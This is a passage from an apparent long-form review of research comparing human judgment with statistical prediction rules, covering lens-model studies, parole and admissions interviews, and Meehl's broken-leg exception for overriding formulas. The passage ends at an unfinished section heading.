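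The typical psychologist had a G of .68, an Rs of .77 and a C of .08. Putting these into the equation shows that inconsistency lowered accuracy by about .07 and C raised it by about .05. Roughly a sixth of the typical psychologist's accuracy therefore came from something that a weighted sum of the scores misses. That contribution was small, but it makes the later claim by Dawes and colleagues, that this residual part of judgment is consistently unrelated to accuracy, too strong for Goldberg's data. In one of the seven groups of patients, C was .19 and the typical psychologist was more accurate than the model, .20 to .13.

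Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings of each profile largely cancelled out their random errors, and the average had an Rs of .89. C also rose, to .13, so the psychologists evidently shared some valid impression that the weighted sum missed and that their individual errors had partly hidden. The average did slightly better than its own model and clearly better than the typical model, so pooling removed much of the judges' inconsistency while keeping what they knew. Pooling takes a lot of work, as Goldberg points out, because every judge has to rate every case. The pooled ratings also did much worse than the five-scale rule.

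### Why the exact weights matter so little

The five-scale rule weights its scores equally, yet its correlation of .44 was almost as high as the .46 that the best possible weights could reach on the same profiles. Dawes calls such a formula *improper* because its weights were not chosen to fit the outcomes as closely as possible. The weights in an improper formula may be equal, come from a model of a judge, or even be random.

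In Dawes's department at the University of Oregon, faculty rated 111 graduate students some years after admission. A formula with fitted weights for test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of .38 with those ratings on new cases. With equal weights, the correlation was .48. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of .19, but that figure is unreliable because only 23 of the students had comparable committee ratings.

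Dawes also used an improper formula to predict marital happiness, subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they had sex. In one study, only 2 of 30 happily married couples argued more often than they had sex, compared with all 12 unhappy couples.

The lens model helps explain why equal weights do so well. The accuracy of any weighted sum of the cues is its correlation with the best formula multiplied by Re, the best formula's accuracy. Suppose that test scores and earlier grades correlate at .5, and that the best formula gives test scores three times as much weight as grades. An equally weighted formula then correlates at .96 with the best one. If the best formula's accuracy is .70, equal weights reach .67.

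Random weights can also do well, provided that both cues count in the right direction. The worst random weights in this example would give test scores a weight of zero. The resulting predictions would still correlate .69 with those of the best formula, which gives an accuracy of about .49, close to the admissions officer's .52 in the earlier example.

In 1974, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan helped establish that the choice of weights often makes little difference, provided every cue counts in the right direction. Equal weights work best when the cues tend to rise and fall together, as test scores and grades do among applicants in general. If the two cues correlated at −.5 instead of .5, predictions from equal weights would correlate at only .76 with those from the best formula.

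Equal weights also avoid shrinkage, the loss of accuracy when fitted weights are applied to new cases. Dawes estimates that a researcher needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal ones.

Anyone who knows which facts are good signs and which are bad ones will probably have a high G, so a high G is weak evidence that a judge can make fine distinctions. For the same reason, judges usually need to apply their weights consistently more than they need better ones. People still have to choose the facts and decide which way each one counts, as they did for Burgess's parole count.

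### Gains and losses from replacing the judge

Goldberg studied only one task, but Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that a model of the judge would improve predictions slightly under almost any realistic conditions. That would make the method useful where nobody can fit a formula to outcomes because they are missing or vague. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, cites three studies in which such models improved companies' production decisions.

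*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) is the largest collection of lens model studies, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments in 259 tasks from 78 papers. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little. In the 2007 version, G averaged .81, Re .79, Rs .80 and C only .05. The judges' average accuracy was .55, and that of their models was .64.

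Averaging obscures a pattern that is directly relevant to tacit knowledge. The table's rows overlap because the same tasks appear under several descriptions.

| Type of task (number) | C | Gain from replacing the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judges were novices (200) | .03 | .11 |
| Judges were experts (27) | .17 | .01 |
| Researchers supplied the cues (211) | .03 | .10 |
| Judges had to work out the cues themselves (40) | .13 | .05 |
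| Laboratory (208) | .04 | .10 |
| Field (48) | .09 | .06 |

When the judges were experts, C was more than three times the overall average, and the gain from replacing them almost disappeared. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that experts may consider things that a linear model can't capture. When judges had to work out the cues for themselves, they probably used information the researchers hadn't put in the formula. Most of the evidence for bootstrapping in this collection comes from novices doing laboratory tasks.

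The experts still weren't more accurate than the novices overall. Their average G was lower (.68 against .83) and their tasks were less predictable, which would have offset what they gained from C.

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) left out studies in which judges received feedback as they went along, because people rarely get it in ordinary work. The models' average gain over the judges was .07. It was .12 in education and .01 in medicine, but in business the models did worse than the judges by .03. The paper doesn't analyze C, since earlier work had put its average at only .08.

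The uncorrected gain of .07 seems safer to use than the corrected figures. Kaufmann and colleagues argue that the gain rises to .23 after correction for measurement error and other flaws in the studies, but they get that figure by subtracting the judges' uncorrected accuracy (.39) from the models' corrected accuracy (.62). Using the judges' corrected accuracy (.45) would give a gain of .17, and even this depends partly on reliability figures that the team had to assume for some fields.

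*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) also found an average gain of .07, across 52 tasks that largely overlap with those of 2013. Kaufmann and Wittmann write that 42 tasks favored the models, but the results they list show a gain in 35 tasks, no difference to two decimal places in 6, and a loss in 11.

Replacing judges with models of their judgments lowered accuracy most in a study where clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from summaries of 30 Rorschach tests. Accuracy fell by .14 or .17 for the clinicians, depending on the group, and by .19 for the students, so clinical experience can't be what the models were missing. Models also did worse than managers who predicted which life insurance salesmen would succeed (by .08), polygraph interpreters (by .06) and general practitioners who decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant (by .05). These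 studies are small, and I would not read much into any one of them, but models did worse in eleven of 52 tasks, which is too many to support a policy of replacing judges blindly.

Some of the gains are also suspect. Two of them, .73 and .67, come from a study in which eight students predicted other students' scores on an attitude scale. A gain of .73 would mean that the judge's accuracy was .23 and the accuracy of the model of that judge was .96. Camerer had put the gain in that study at .08.

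Kaufmann and Wittmann put the average gain at .12 for novices and .03 for experts, which fits Karelaia and Hogarth's pattern. They then question the pattern because a second analysis gives .13 for experts and .02 for novices, but those two figures appear to be swapped. The second analysis uses the 2013 averages, in which experts had a G of .57, an Re of .68 and an accuracy of .37. Multiplying G by Re and subtracting accuracy gives experts a gain of .02. The evidence that the gain is smaller for experts than for novices is therefore stronger than Kaufmann and Wittmann suggest.

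### Where judges lose accuracy

Inconsistency is the best-documented cause of error in these studies. Goldberg blames boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, which lead a clinician to rate the same profile differently on different occasions. This random variation can't improve accuracy and usually reduces it.

Rs is an imperfect measure of inconsistency, though, because a judge who consistently applies a complicated policy will also depart from a weighted sum. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average correlation of .78 between professionals' first and second judgments of the same cases. If that is typical, about 22% of the variation in judgments is random, whereas an Rs of .80 leaves 36% unexplained by the weighted sum. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies, but it suggests that judges have some consistent habits that the weighted sum doesn't capture.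 Since C is usually small, most of those habits don't seem to predict the outcome.

An early experiment shows that inconsistency can reduce accuracy more than an oversimplified formula does. Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson trained people to score objects by size, shape and color. After long practice with feedback, one person's judgments had a correlation of .84 with the right answers. A linear model of that person's judgments reached .89, even though the experimenters had deliberately made the scoring rule non-linear.

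Giving the evidence poor weights is a separate problem, and a model of the judge reproduces those weights. In the Hodgkin's disease study, a model of the doctors' overall ratings did no better than the ratings themselves, and only a formula fitted to the patients' actual survival could improve on them.

This problem is easy to exaggerate. Kaufmann and colleagues report a G of only .17 and an Re of .80 for experts in psychology, but the "best" weights in those studies were probably mostly noise. Three of the four tasks behind those figures had 17 or 19 cues and only 33 or 40 cases. By a formula that Dawes and colleagues give, 19 useless cues would be expected to explain about 49% of the variation in 40 cases by chance alone, which corresponds to an Re of about .70. The low G is therefore poor evidence that the experts ignored useful cues.

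Experience doesn't correct either fault, partly because judges lack feedback on their predictions. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists check their predictions against their clients' lives years later, and keep records good enough to stop them from falsely remembering that they "knew it all along". Parole boards and admissions committees face much the same problem.

Even prompt feedback may teach little if it consists only of outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that learning the right answer after each judgment improved performance, once they allowed for other differences between the studies. Information about how the cues relate to the outcome did help. This fits the practice study, in which the judges failed to catch up with the five-scale rule. A single outcome depends partly on luck, such as which old friends a parolee happens to meet in the first days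 out of prison. Someone who learns from one case at a time can easily mistake that luck for evidence about the cues, while a formula fitted to a thousand cases averages most of it out.

### What judges with only a file could have shown

Most of the judges in Kaufmann and Wittmann's collection worked from written profiles. Where they had the same cues as the formula, C can reflect only a better way of combining those cues. These studies therefore test one kind of tacit knowledge, which might let an expert see a pattern in a set of scores. They find a little of it, but usually too little to make up for the judge's inconsistency.

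They provide much less evidence about what a person picks up by being present. The average C of .05 is also partly an assumption, because Karelaia and Hogarth entered a zero wherever an experimental paper reported no value. That is reasonable for laboratory tasks in which the researchers invented the outcomes, but it means many of the zeros come from tasks where judges had nothing extra to know. In the 40 tasks where judges had to work out the cues themselves, C was .13, and the models still did better by .05.

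A prison warden who has watched someone for years has far more information about that person than a psychologist with a page of MMPI scores. Studies of judges who have more than the file can test whether this extra knowledge improves predictions, as can newer tests that look for private information directly in people's decisions.

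## Do people predict better when they have met the person or seen the case?

In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin published an early test of whether meeting someone helps people predict better. He compared counselors' predictions of first-year college students' grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and high school grades. Grove and Meehl report that the counselors had both of these, plus notes from a preliminary interviewer, a vocational interest test, a personality inventory, further aptitude and achievement tests, and an eight-page form covering such things as hobbies, books in the home and whether the student had a quiet place to study. After reading all this, the counselor interviewed the student before classes began.

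For women, the counselors and the equation were about equally accurate. For men, the equation accounted for an additional 8% of the variation in grades, roughly the difference between a correlation of .35 and one of .45. The counselors could have matched the equation by using only its two facts and weighting them sensibly. We can't tell from Sarbin's comparison whether their other information was useless or they misused it.

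### Parole interviews in Pennsylvania

Parole boards have to judge risk all the time, whereas predicting grades was only a small part of a counselor's work. Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982), in *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, studied 1,035 prisoners whom members of the Pennsylvania board interviewed in 1977 and 1978. The board member typically spent five to ten minutes on the file, met the prisoner, and then filled in a questionnaire rating the prisoner's risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime, potential for assault and prospects under supervision. The researchers followed 838 of the prisoners for a year after their release.

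About a quarter of the parolees failed by the board's definition, mostly because they went back to prison or absconded. Carroll and colleagues compared the four ratings, the initial parole decision and two earlier staff recommendations with four measures of how the parolees did. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the largest was .06. But among the 88 parolees convicted of new crimes, those the interviewers had rated higher for assault tended to have committed more serious ones (a correlation of .27).

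A formula based on the type of offense, the length of the criminal record and minor misconduct in prison had a correlation of .22 with failure, which is much better than the interviewers' .06 but still poor. It made no more correct predictions than assuming that everyone would succeed. The board's research staff had also picked those three facts and fitted their weights using the same parolees, so the correlation would probably be lower for other parolees. But an early version of the federal salient factor score had a correlation of about .3 on both its original cases and new ones, so the formula's lead over the interviewers probably isn't just a result of fitting.

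The follow-up was somewhat unfair to the interviewers, because it left out prisoners who were not released on parole in Pennsylvania. That excluded 34% of those with a poor rating for their prospects under supervision, but only 10% of the others. But if 15 prisoners in 100 had a poor rating, a standard correction for the missing cases would raise a correlation of .06 to only about .07. Carroll and colleagues considered whether close supervision kept the riskiest parolees out of trouble and so made accurate forecasts look wrong. They found little support for this in research on rehabilitation, and close supervision would also reveal more violations.

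The interviews affected what the board members thought. Their ratings of a prisoner's credibility had little to do with anything in the file, but were related to their ratings of risk and prospects. Carroll and colleagues also cite an earlier Pennsylvania study in which ratings of the prisoner's honesty predicted whether interviewers would change their recommendation after the meeting. The board members evidently learned something from the interviews, or thought they did, and acted on it, but their forecasts still had almost no predictive value.

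The interviewers' rating of whether a prisoner had an alcohol problem was one of only three facts that predicted conviction for a new crime, along with age and type of offense, but their rating of the overall risk of crime had no predictive value. The alcohol ratings agreed closely with the files, so the interviewers may not have learned about the drinking from the interviews. Like the doctors who read biopsy slides, they identified a relevant fact but did not make good use of it in their overall judgment.

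Board members may have given too much weight to conduct in prison. Prisoners who broke minor rules were more likely to break the conditions of their parole, but conduct in prison was unrelated to new crimes. Carroll and colleagues offer this explanation cautiously, because a board member who had already decided to refuse parole for bad conduct might have rated the prisoner's prospects lower to match that decision.

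### Extra information across many studies

The 2000 article on Grove's review separates studies in which clinicians had more information than the rule from those in which both had the same information. On Grove's common scale, the rule's advantage was 0.10 when clinicians had more information and 0.11 when they had the same. On average, the extra information seems to have barely helped clinicians.

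The rule's advantage over clinicians was larger in studies where the clinicians had interview data (0.224) than in studies where they did not (0.070). If a clinician is right half the time, the first figure corresponds to a rule that is right about 72% of the time, and the second to one that is right about 57% of the time.

This does not show that interviews made the clinicians worse, because the studies also differed in the people and outcomes they covered, and interviews are more common in some tasks than in others. Someone who predicts how a psychiatric patient will fare over the next year has usually met the patient, while someone who sorts test profiles may not have. If people do especially badly against rules at tasks that usually involve interviews, the gap will be larger in the studies with interviews even if the interviews do no harm.

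In the same review, clinicians had more information than the rule in seven of the eight studies where they predicted better. This is some evidence that extra information can help, but it is limited because clinicians had more information in most of the studies overall. If they had more in 60% of all the studies, eight studies picked at random would include at least seven of that kind about one time in ten. If they had more in 75%, this would happen more than one time in three.

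### Experiments with and without an interview

A better test is to have the same people make predictions with and without an interview. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, did this with 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each interviewed another student for 20 minutes, then predicted that student's average grade for one semester. Most also predicted the average grade of a second student they had not met. For both predictions, the experimenters gave them some background information and the student's earlier average, and told them that the earlier average was the best statistical predictor at their university. In a second study, 64 other students watched a recorded interview instead of conducting one.

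The table gives the correlations with the grades that the students went on to get.

| Source of the prediction | Judges conducted the interview | Judges watched a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, after an interview | .31 | .28 |
| Judges, without an interview | .61 | .26 |
| Earlier grades alone | .65 | .37 |

Neither study found that an interview helped. In the first, the interview halved the correlation, which Dana and colleagues attribute to *dilution*, people's tendency to rely less on good evidence when they also have a lot of irrelevant detail. The second study found no such loss, mainly because its predictions without an interview were much worse than those in the first.

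In some of the interviews in the first study, the interviewee stopped answering truthfully after a break halfway through and secretly chose each answer by looking at the first letters of the last two words of the question. No interviewer exposed the trick. Predictions by the interviewers who got these random answers had a correlation of .42 with the actual grades, compared with .29 for interviewers who could ask whatever they liked and got honest answers, though that difference could easily be chance. The interviewers who got random answers were also just as likely to say they had learned something valuable. Dana and colleagues use the term *sensemaking* for people's ability to build a coherent impression of someone from almost any set of answers.

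In the second study, the experimenters told the viewers afterwards that half the recordings contained random answers. Of the 32 who had seen one of these, 19 thought the answers were genuine. A third group of 169 students read a description of the experiment and ranked the types of interview by how much they would help, and 57% ranked an interview with random answers above no interview.

These results are good evidence that feeling informed by an interview means little. I put less weight on the size of the loss in accuracy, because the first study had many judges but they predicted only seven semester grades, from five interviewees. The correlation between earlier and later grades across those seven is about .62, but it rises to about .84 without the interviewee who had the lowest earlier average and then did much better than expected. The second study had only eight interviewees. Dana and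 colleagues found a significant loss when they combined the two studies and allowed for differences between interviewees, but a replication with a few hundred interviewees would be far more convincing.

Experienced managers make similar mistakes. *Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel Vecchiola, 2016) reports experiments with people responsible for hiring. According to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, the managers saw pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and tried to pick the better performer. All saw scores from intelligence and conscientiousness tests, and some also saw a score from an unstructured interview. Those who saw the interview score chose less accurately and were more overconfident. When students did a similar task and bet points on their choices, those with interview scores lost more of their bets.

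The managers never met the employees, so this experiment shows how people use someone else's impression from a meeting, not what they learn from a meeting themselves. That impression was a single extra number, which the managers could have ignored, but they predicted worse with it than without it. The distractions of a live conversation therefore can't fully explain why people predict poorly after interviews.

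### A medical school that admitted its rejects

Laboratory judges have little at stake, but a real medical school also provided a comparison. In 1979, as Dana and colleagues recount, the Texas legislature made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. DeVaul and colleagues reported in 1987 that, by the end of medical school and one further year of training, these 50 and the students originally accepted did not differ meaningfully in dropout rates, academic and clinical performance, or honors.

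With only 50 such students, a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The training may also have brought weaker students up to standard. Still, the school had turned these students away because of their interviews, and nothing in their later records suggested that it had been right to do so.

In another study, *The roles of personal interview and cognitive abilities at admission*, medical students with high interview ratings at admission tended to get high ratings for their work in internal medicine in their sixth year. The students rated highest in internal medicine had an average interview rating only 0.1 higher than the others, partly because the school had admitted only applicants who interviewed well. Both ratings were also opinions of people who had met the student. If a confident manner impresses both interviewers and supervising doctors, the interview could predict the later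 rating without predicting how well patients do.

### Interviews with more structure

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems worth asking and forms an overall impression. In a *structured* interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same questions about the job and scores each answer against a fixed scale, so adding up the scores takes no judgment.

Structured interviews predict job performance well. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts their average correlation with performance at .42, the highest of any selection method in the paper. The figure is .31 for tests of general mental ability and .19 for unstructured interviews. All these figures include statistical corrections, which are controversial. Oh, Le and Roth (2023) replied that Sackett and colleagues were wrong to advise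 against one correction, which adjusts for the fact that many studies test only people who already have the job. That correction would generally raise the estimates, so the dispute is mostly about how the methods rank and gives no reason to think that structured interviews predict poorly.

This is strong evidence against the view that talking to applicants is useless, but it gives little support to the argument that the person on the spot should decide. In a structured interview, the interviewer gives up most of the freedom that argument is meant to protect, including the choice of questions and often the choice of how to combine the answers. Some of the advantage may also come from better questions, in which case a written test with the same questions might do nearly as well.

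*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test, whether a person or the AI had conducted the interview. When the AI conducted it, applicants were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be working there after 30 days. The last two figures are almost the same, so the additional recruits apparently stayed about as often as everyone else.

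Recruits from the AI interviews did not leave sooner than those whom recruiters had interviewed themselves, at least in the first month. This suggests that recruiters did not need to talk to applicants themselves to choose well, although staying for a month is a crude measure of job performance. The transcripts show that the AI drew out more information relevant to hiring. Recruiters also gave more weight to test scores after AI interviews, as one would expect if meeting an applicant dilutes other evidence, though the experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

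### Is the information poor, or do people misuse it?

In hiring, misuse of information seems to me a bigger problem than a lack of it, though both occur. Applicants do reveal useful information in conversation, since structured interviews help predict performance. Much of that predictive value disappears when interviewers choose their own questions and rely on a general impression. Kuncel and colleagues similarly found that when assessors already had plenty of information on each applicant, a formula made better use of it than they did.

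A 20-minute interview probably provides little useful information for predicting grades. Honest answers helped the Carnegie Mellon interviewers no more than random ones, and a student's earlier grades already reflect years of ability and effort. The parole study is more ambiguous because even the formula predicted little. Perhaps nobody could have learned much about a prisoner's next year from one interview.

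In medicine, the doctors who matched or beat published rules had examined their patients, and an examination collects facts in a much more disciplined way than a free conversation does. But we can't tell from those studies whether the doctors also noticed something they did not record.

Nearly all the evidence against interviews concerns short meetings between strangers. The Pennsylvania interviewers had nothing like the knowledge of a warden who has watched a prisoner for ten years. The closest comparison is the small study in which faculty, who may have known their graduate students well, predicted their success better than a formula did. To find out how much long acquaintance usually helps, researchers would need to collect predictions from wardens, teachers or ward nurses before the outcome is known, then check whether adding those predictions to a good formula makes it more accurate.

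## When is it right to set the rule aside?

Even the strongest supporters of rules think people should sometimes ignore them. In his 1954 book, Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation predicts who will go to the movies on a given night. In Grove and Meehl's retelling, the equation uses facts such as a professor's occupation and age to give a probability of .84 that the professor will go this Friday. Then the sociologist learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would still predict that the professor will go. The broken-leg exception takes its name from this example.

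Meehl came back to the example in 1957 and gave four reasons why this override is safe:

- The broken leg is an objective fact. Anyone who looks at the cast will agree that it is there.
- Its link to the outcome is close to perfect. Almost nobody in a hip cast goes out to the movies, and everyone knows this from ordinary experience.
- The link does not depend on other factors. A hip cast keeps people at home whether they are young or old, and whether or not they love films.
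- The prediction does not need any doubtful theory. Psychologists of every school agree about what a broken leg does.

Meehl contrasted this with the case of a clinician who wants to set the formula aside for a patient called Jones because of a supposed "mother problem". Clinicians might disagree about whether Jones has such a problem, and probably nobody has counted how often patients with one do what the clinician expects. Its effect might also depend on the rest of Jones's personality, and the inference rests on a theory that many other clinicians reject.

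In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, a chapter of their 2005 book, the philosophers Bishop and Trout recall that experts long blamed infantile autism on rejection by the mother. The evidence for this theory, which did real harm, was that parents of autistic children could easily remember times when they had not been accepting of their child. Most parents could probably remember such times, but the story was easy to tell and seemed to explain a great deal.

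Many of the facts that tempt people to override a rule fall somewhere between the cast and the mother problem. Calvin Alexander, the prisoner who lost his parole hearing in Louisiana, was nearly blind, which a doctor can verify. But near-blindness makes some crimes almost impossible and others, such as selling drugs, only somewhat harder. A parole board could reasonably have lowered its estimate of his risk, but it would have had to guess by how much.

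### How strong a fact needs to be

A relevant fact can still be too weak to reverse a prediction. The professor's .84 probability of going to the movies is equivalent to odds of 5.25 to 1. Suppose the sociologist hears about a cold instead of a broken leg, and the professor has a cold twice as often on Fridays when he stays home as on Fridays when he goes to the movies. The cold halves the odds to about 2.6 to 1, which is still a 72% chance. To reverse the prediction, a fact would have to be more than five times as common on the nights he stays home. A hip cast easily meets that standard, but few facts a parole board learns in a hearing would.

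This calculation also assumes that the rule doesn't already include the fact in some other form. If a parole score includes work history, part of what a recent dismissal reveals about a prisoner is already in the score. A board member who lowers the prediction again because of the dismissal counts that part twice.

When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a weaker fact may be enough to justify overriding the rule. Suppose a doctor thinks missing one blood clot is as bad as ordering nine needless scans. She should then order a scan whenever the chance of a clot is above 10%. If a rule puts the chance at 5% and she learns something that raises it to 15%, she should override the rule, even though the patient probably has no clot. Anyone who counts only correct diagnoses will see most of these overrides as mistakes.

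### Why rules leave out rare facts

Statisticians need many examples of a fact to work out how much weight to give it. Burgess had records of 3,000 parolees, so a fact true of one parolee in a thousand would appear about three times, which is far too few to learn from. Examples become scarce even faster when facts are combined. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, which would leave Burgess with about three parolees for each combination.

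Grove and Meehl use Meehl himself as an example of how insurers decide how many facts about a person to use. The death rate for white men of 75 comes from a huge number of records. Meehl had a heart valve damaged by rheumatic fever, which raised his risk, and he walked five miles a day, which lowered it. Each added fact makes the group more like Meehl but leaves fewer people in it. An insurer could go on adding facts, but it stops when the gain no longer justifies the work. If its examining doctor then disagrees with a strong actuarial finding, the insurer follows the finding.

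Grove and Meehl argue that facts this rare still matter, partly because a wrong prediction matters to the patient, however unusual the reason for it, and partly because there are many different rare facts. If 200 unrelated facts were each true of one case in a thousand, about 18% of all cases would have at least one of them. So even if it is right to leave every one of these facts out of a rule, the rule could still need correcting in a sizable share of cases.

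### Do the comparisons show that overrides are usually wrong?

Grove and Meehl think the studies comparing people with rules already show that most overrides are mistakes. Their argument is simplest for yes-or-no predictions. When the person and the rule agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their hit rates must come from the cases where they disagree, and in each of those exactly one of them is right. If people were right in most of the disagreements, they would beat the rule overall. In the studies they generally don't, so people cannot usually be right when they go against the rule.

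The arithmetic is sound, but Grove and Meehl's conclusion that overrides "tend to be incorrect" is a little too strong, because nearly half the studies in Grove's review were ties. When the person and the formula are exactly tied, the person is right in half of the cases where they disagree.

A bigger difficulty, which Grove and Meehl raise themselves, is that a clinician who disagrees with the formula may not be making a deliberate exception. The clinician may have given the same facts poor weights or applied those weights inconsistently, and the lens model studies suggest that this happens a lot. A clinician's few good exceptions could then be lost among a larger number of careless disagreements.

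An invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no cases shows how this could happen. The person and the rule reach the same answer in 800 cases and different answers in 200. In 40 of those 200, the person has noticed a true exception, and in the other 160 the person has judged the ordinary facts differently.

| | Cases | Person right | Rule right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| They disagree over a true exception | 40 | 36 | 4 |
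| They disagree for other reasons | 160 | 56 | 104 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **692** | **708** |

The rule makes 708 correct predictions and the person makes 692, but the person is right in 90% of the 40 true exceptions. Using the person's predictions in those 40 cases and the rule's in all the others would give 740 correct predictions. A hospital that looked only at the totals might ban overrides, and would then get 32 fewer predictions right.

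It could do even worse if it discouraged exceptions without getting people to use the rule. If the person stopped acting on the 40 exceptions but kept judging the other cases unaided, the total would fall to 660. Grove and Meehl warn of this danger. Telling clinicians to stop looking for broken legs does not make their other judgments more consistent.

The person can misidentify some exceptions and still improve on the rule. In the example, mistaking one of the 160 ordinary disagreements for an exception loses 0.3 of a correct prediction on average, so the person could do this about 106 times before losing the gain of 32. But if there were only 10 true exceptions and the person were right in 9, the gain would be 8, and 27 such mistakes would cancel it. The rarer true exceptions are, the more cautious people should be about thinking they have found one.

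Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for overriding the rule, which is sensible if well-founded exceptions are rare. But in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated such exceptions from careless disagreements with the rule, so nobody could say how rare well-founded exceptions were.

### Experiments in which judges saw the rule's answer

Some researchers have tested overrides more directly by giving people a rule and letting them depart from it. Goldberg did this with his rule for MMPI profiles, and according to Dawes and colleagues, the experts were still less accurate than the rule alone.

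In 1986 Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen copied this design with baseball. They asked people to pick the winners of the National League's Most Valuable Player award between 1940 and 1961, and told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70% of the time. Anyone who always followed that rule would have made 14 correct choices, and on average people made fewer. Those who knew a lot about baseball may have been more likely to remember who had won, but they did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Their expertise may not have been very relevant, however, because the test used to measure it covered the game's rules and terminology, not its history.

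The most often cited clinical experiment, reported in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage* (Leli and Filskov, 1984), used intelligence test results from only 24 people, half of whom had brain damage. The rule compared each person's IQ with the IQ expected from their education and occupation. Five experienced clinicians and five interns classified the cases unaided, then classified them again with the rule's answers in front of them, after reading that the rule had predicted well in the past.

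| | Without the rule's answer | With the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interns | 63% | 67% |
| Clinicians | 58% | 75% |
| Rule alone | 83% | 83% |

*50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough* (Bishop and Trout, 2002) cites this study and Goldberg's as evidence that experts who may override a rule "inevitably" see too many broken legs and predict less reliably than the rule alone. The interns' results fit that claim. But the clinicians improved a good deal once they saw the rule's answer, and their remaining gap with the rule was not statistically significant. Two of the five clinicians matched the rule's 20 correct answers, and a third got 21.

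The percentages also probably understate the accuracy of individual judges, including the interns, because Leli and Filskov counted a case as correct for a group only if at least four of its five members got it right. Five people who were each right 75% of the time, and made unrelated mistakes, would meet that standard in only 63% of cases. Even so, nine of the ten judges did worse than the rule when they worked unaided, and one tied with it. The experiment is good evidence that people should want to see the rule's answer, but weak evidence that experienced people make that answer worse.

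Dawes and colleagues, who are skeptical of letting clinicians "improve" on a model, concede that researchers have tried this in only a few contexts. Those contexts also gave participants little chance to find a decisive fact like the professor's broken leg. The clinicians in Leli and Filskov's experiment had a page of test scores and background facts and never met the people they were judging, so they could not have noticed anything like a cast. These experiments show that people often depart from a rule when they have no special reason to, which is a good argument for caution. But they hardly test what happens when someone does have a decisive new fact, and judges, managers and doctors who override rules at work are more likely to have one.

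An episode at the University of Oregon suggests another reason why people find too many exceptions. The psychology department planned to screen out graduate applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only those who had passed, but he secretly included any applicants below the cut-off who seemed to have a special strength that grades and scores did not reflect. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. Dawes and colleagues explain that for every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was another above it with a comparable one.

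This shows how a strength in one applicant's file can look like a reason for an exception until the file is compared with the others. A warden's praise for one prisoner may also be a weaker reason than it seems, because other prisoners with better scores may have earned similar praise. The admissions example does not prove that the cut-off was right, because the committee's ratings do not measure how well those applicants would have done.

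### Meehl's confidence test

In the 1957 paper Meehl also proposed a way to find out whether a clinician's exceptions are worth allowing. The clinician predicts the outcome of every case and records how confident they are before anyone knows the outcome. Once the outcomes are known, someone takes the cases where the clinician disagreed with the formula and calculates how often the clinician was right at each level of confidence. If the clinician's most confident disagreements usually proved right, the clinician may override the formula in future when equally confident. The formula's prediction is used in all other cases.

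The confidence test allows for tacit knowledge better than the four features of the broken leg do. Someone who senses that a patient is in danger but can't say why could never supply the objective fact and undisputed theory those features require, but needs only a good record to pass the confidence test. The resulting policy is itself a form of mechanical prediction, with the clinician's stated confidence as one of its inputs.

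Building a record takes a long time, however. If 4% of cases are true exceptions, as in the invented example, a clinician will see about 500 cases before meeting 20 exceptions. Even 14 correct calls out of 20 would be only modest evidence of skill, because a person tossing a coin would do that well about 6% of the time. A parole board would also have to wait a year or more for each outcome. Board members could pool their records, but the pooled record might not show that only one of them is good at spotting exceptions.

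The test works only if people's confidence rises with their accuracy. Bishop and Trout describe a 1977 experiment in which Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people about the most common causes of death in the United States, and for the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time.

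Bishop and Trout rightly treat these figures as evidence of overconfidence. But the figures are less damaging to Meehl's proposal than they look, because the people who felt more certain were also right more often. Meehl's test measures how often a clinician is right when they feel that sure, so their stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate. A clinician who says "99%" and is right 73% of the time may still be worth following if the formula is right less often in those same cases.

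Leli and Filskov's results are less encouraging. Without the rule's answer, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged only .19 for the interns and .13 for the clinicians, and for some judges it was negative. With the rule's answer, the averages rose to .50 and .27, perhaps because the judges felt surer when the rule agreed with them and were also right more often then. These correlations are hard to interpret, because Leli and Filskov later take them as a sign that some interns felt more confident whenever they classified someone as unimpaired. They also do not report confidence separately for the cases where the judge went against the rule, which Meehl's test requires.

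### When a good theory justifies an override

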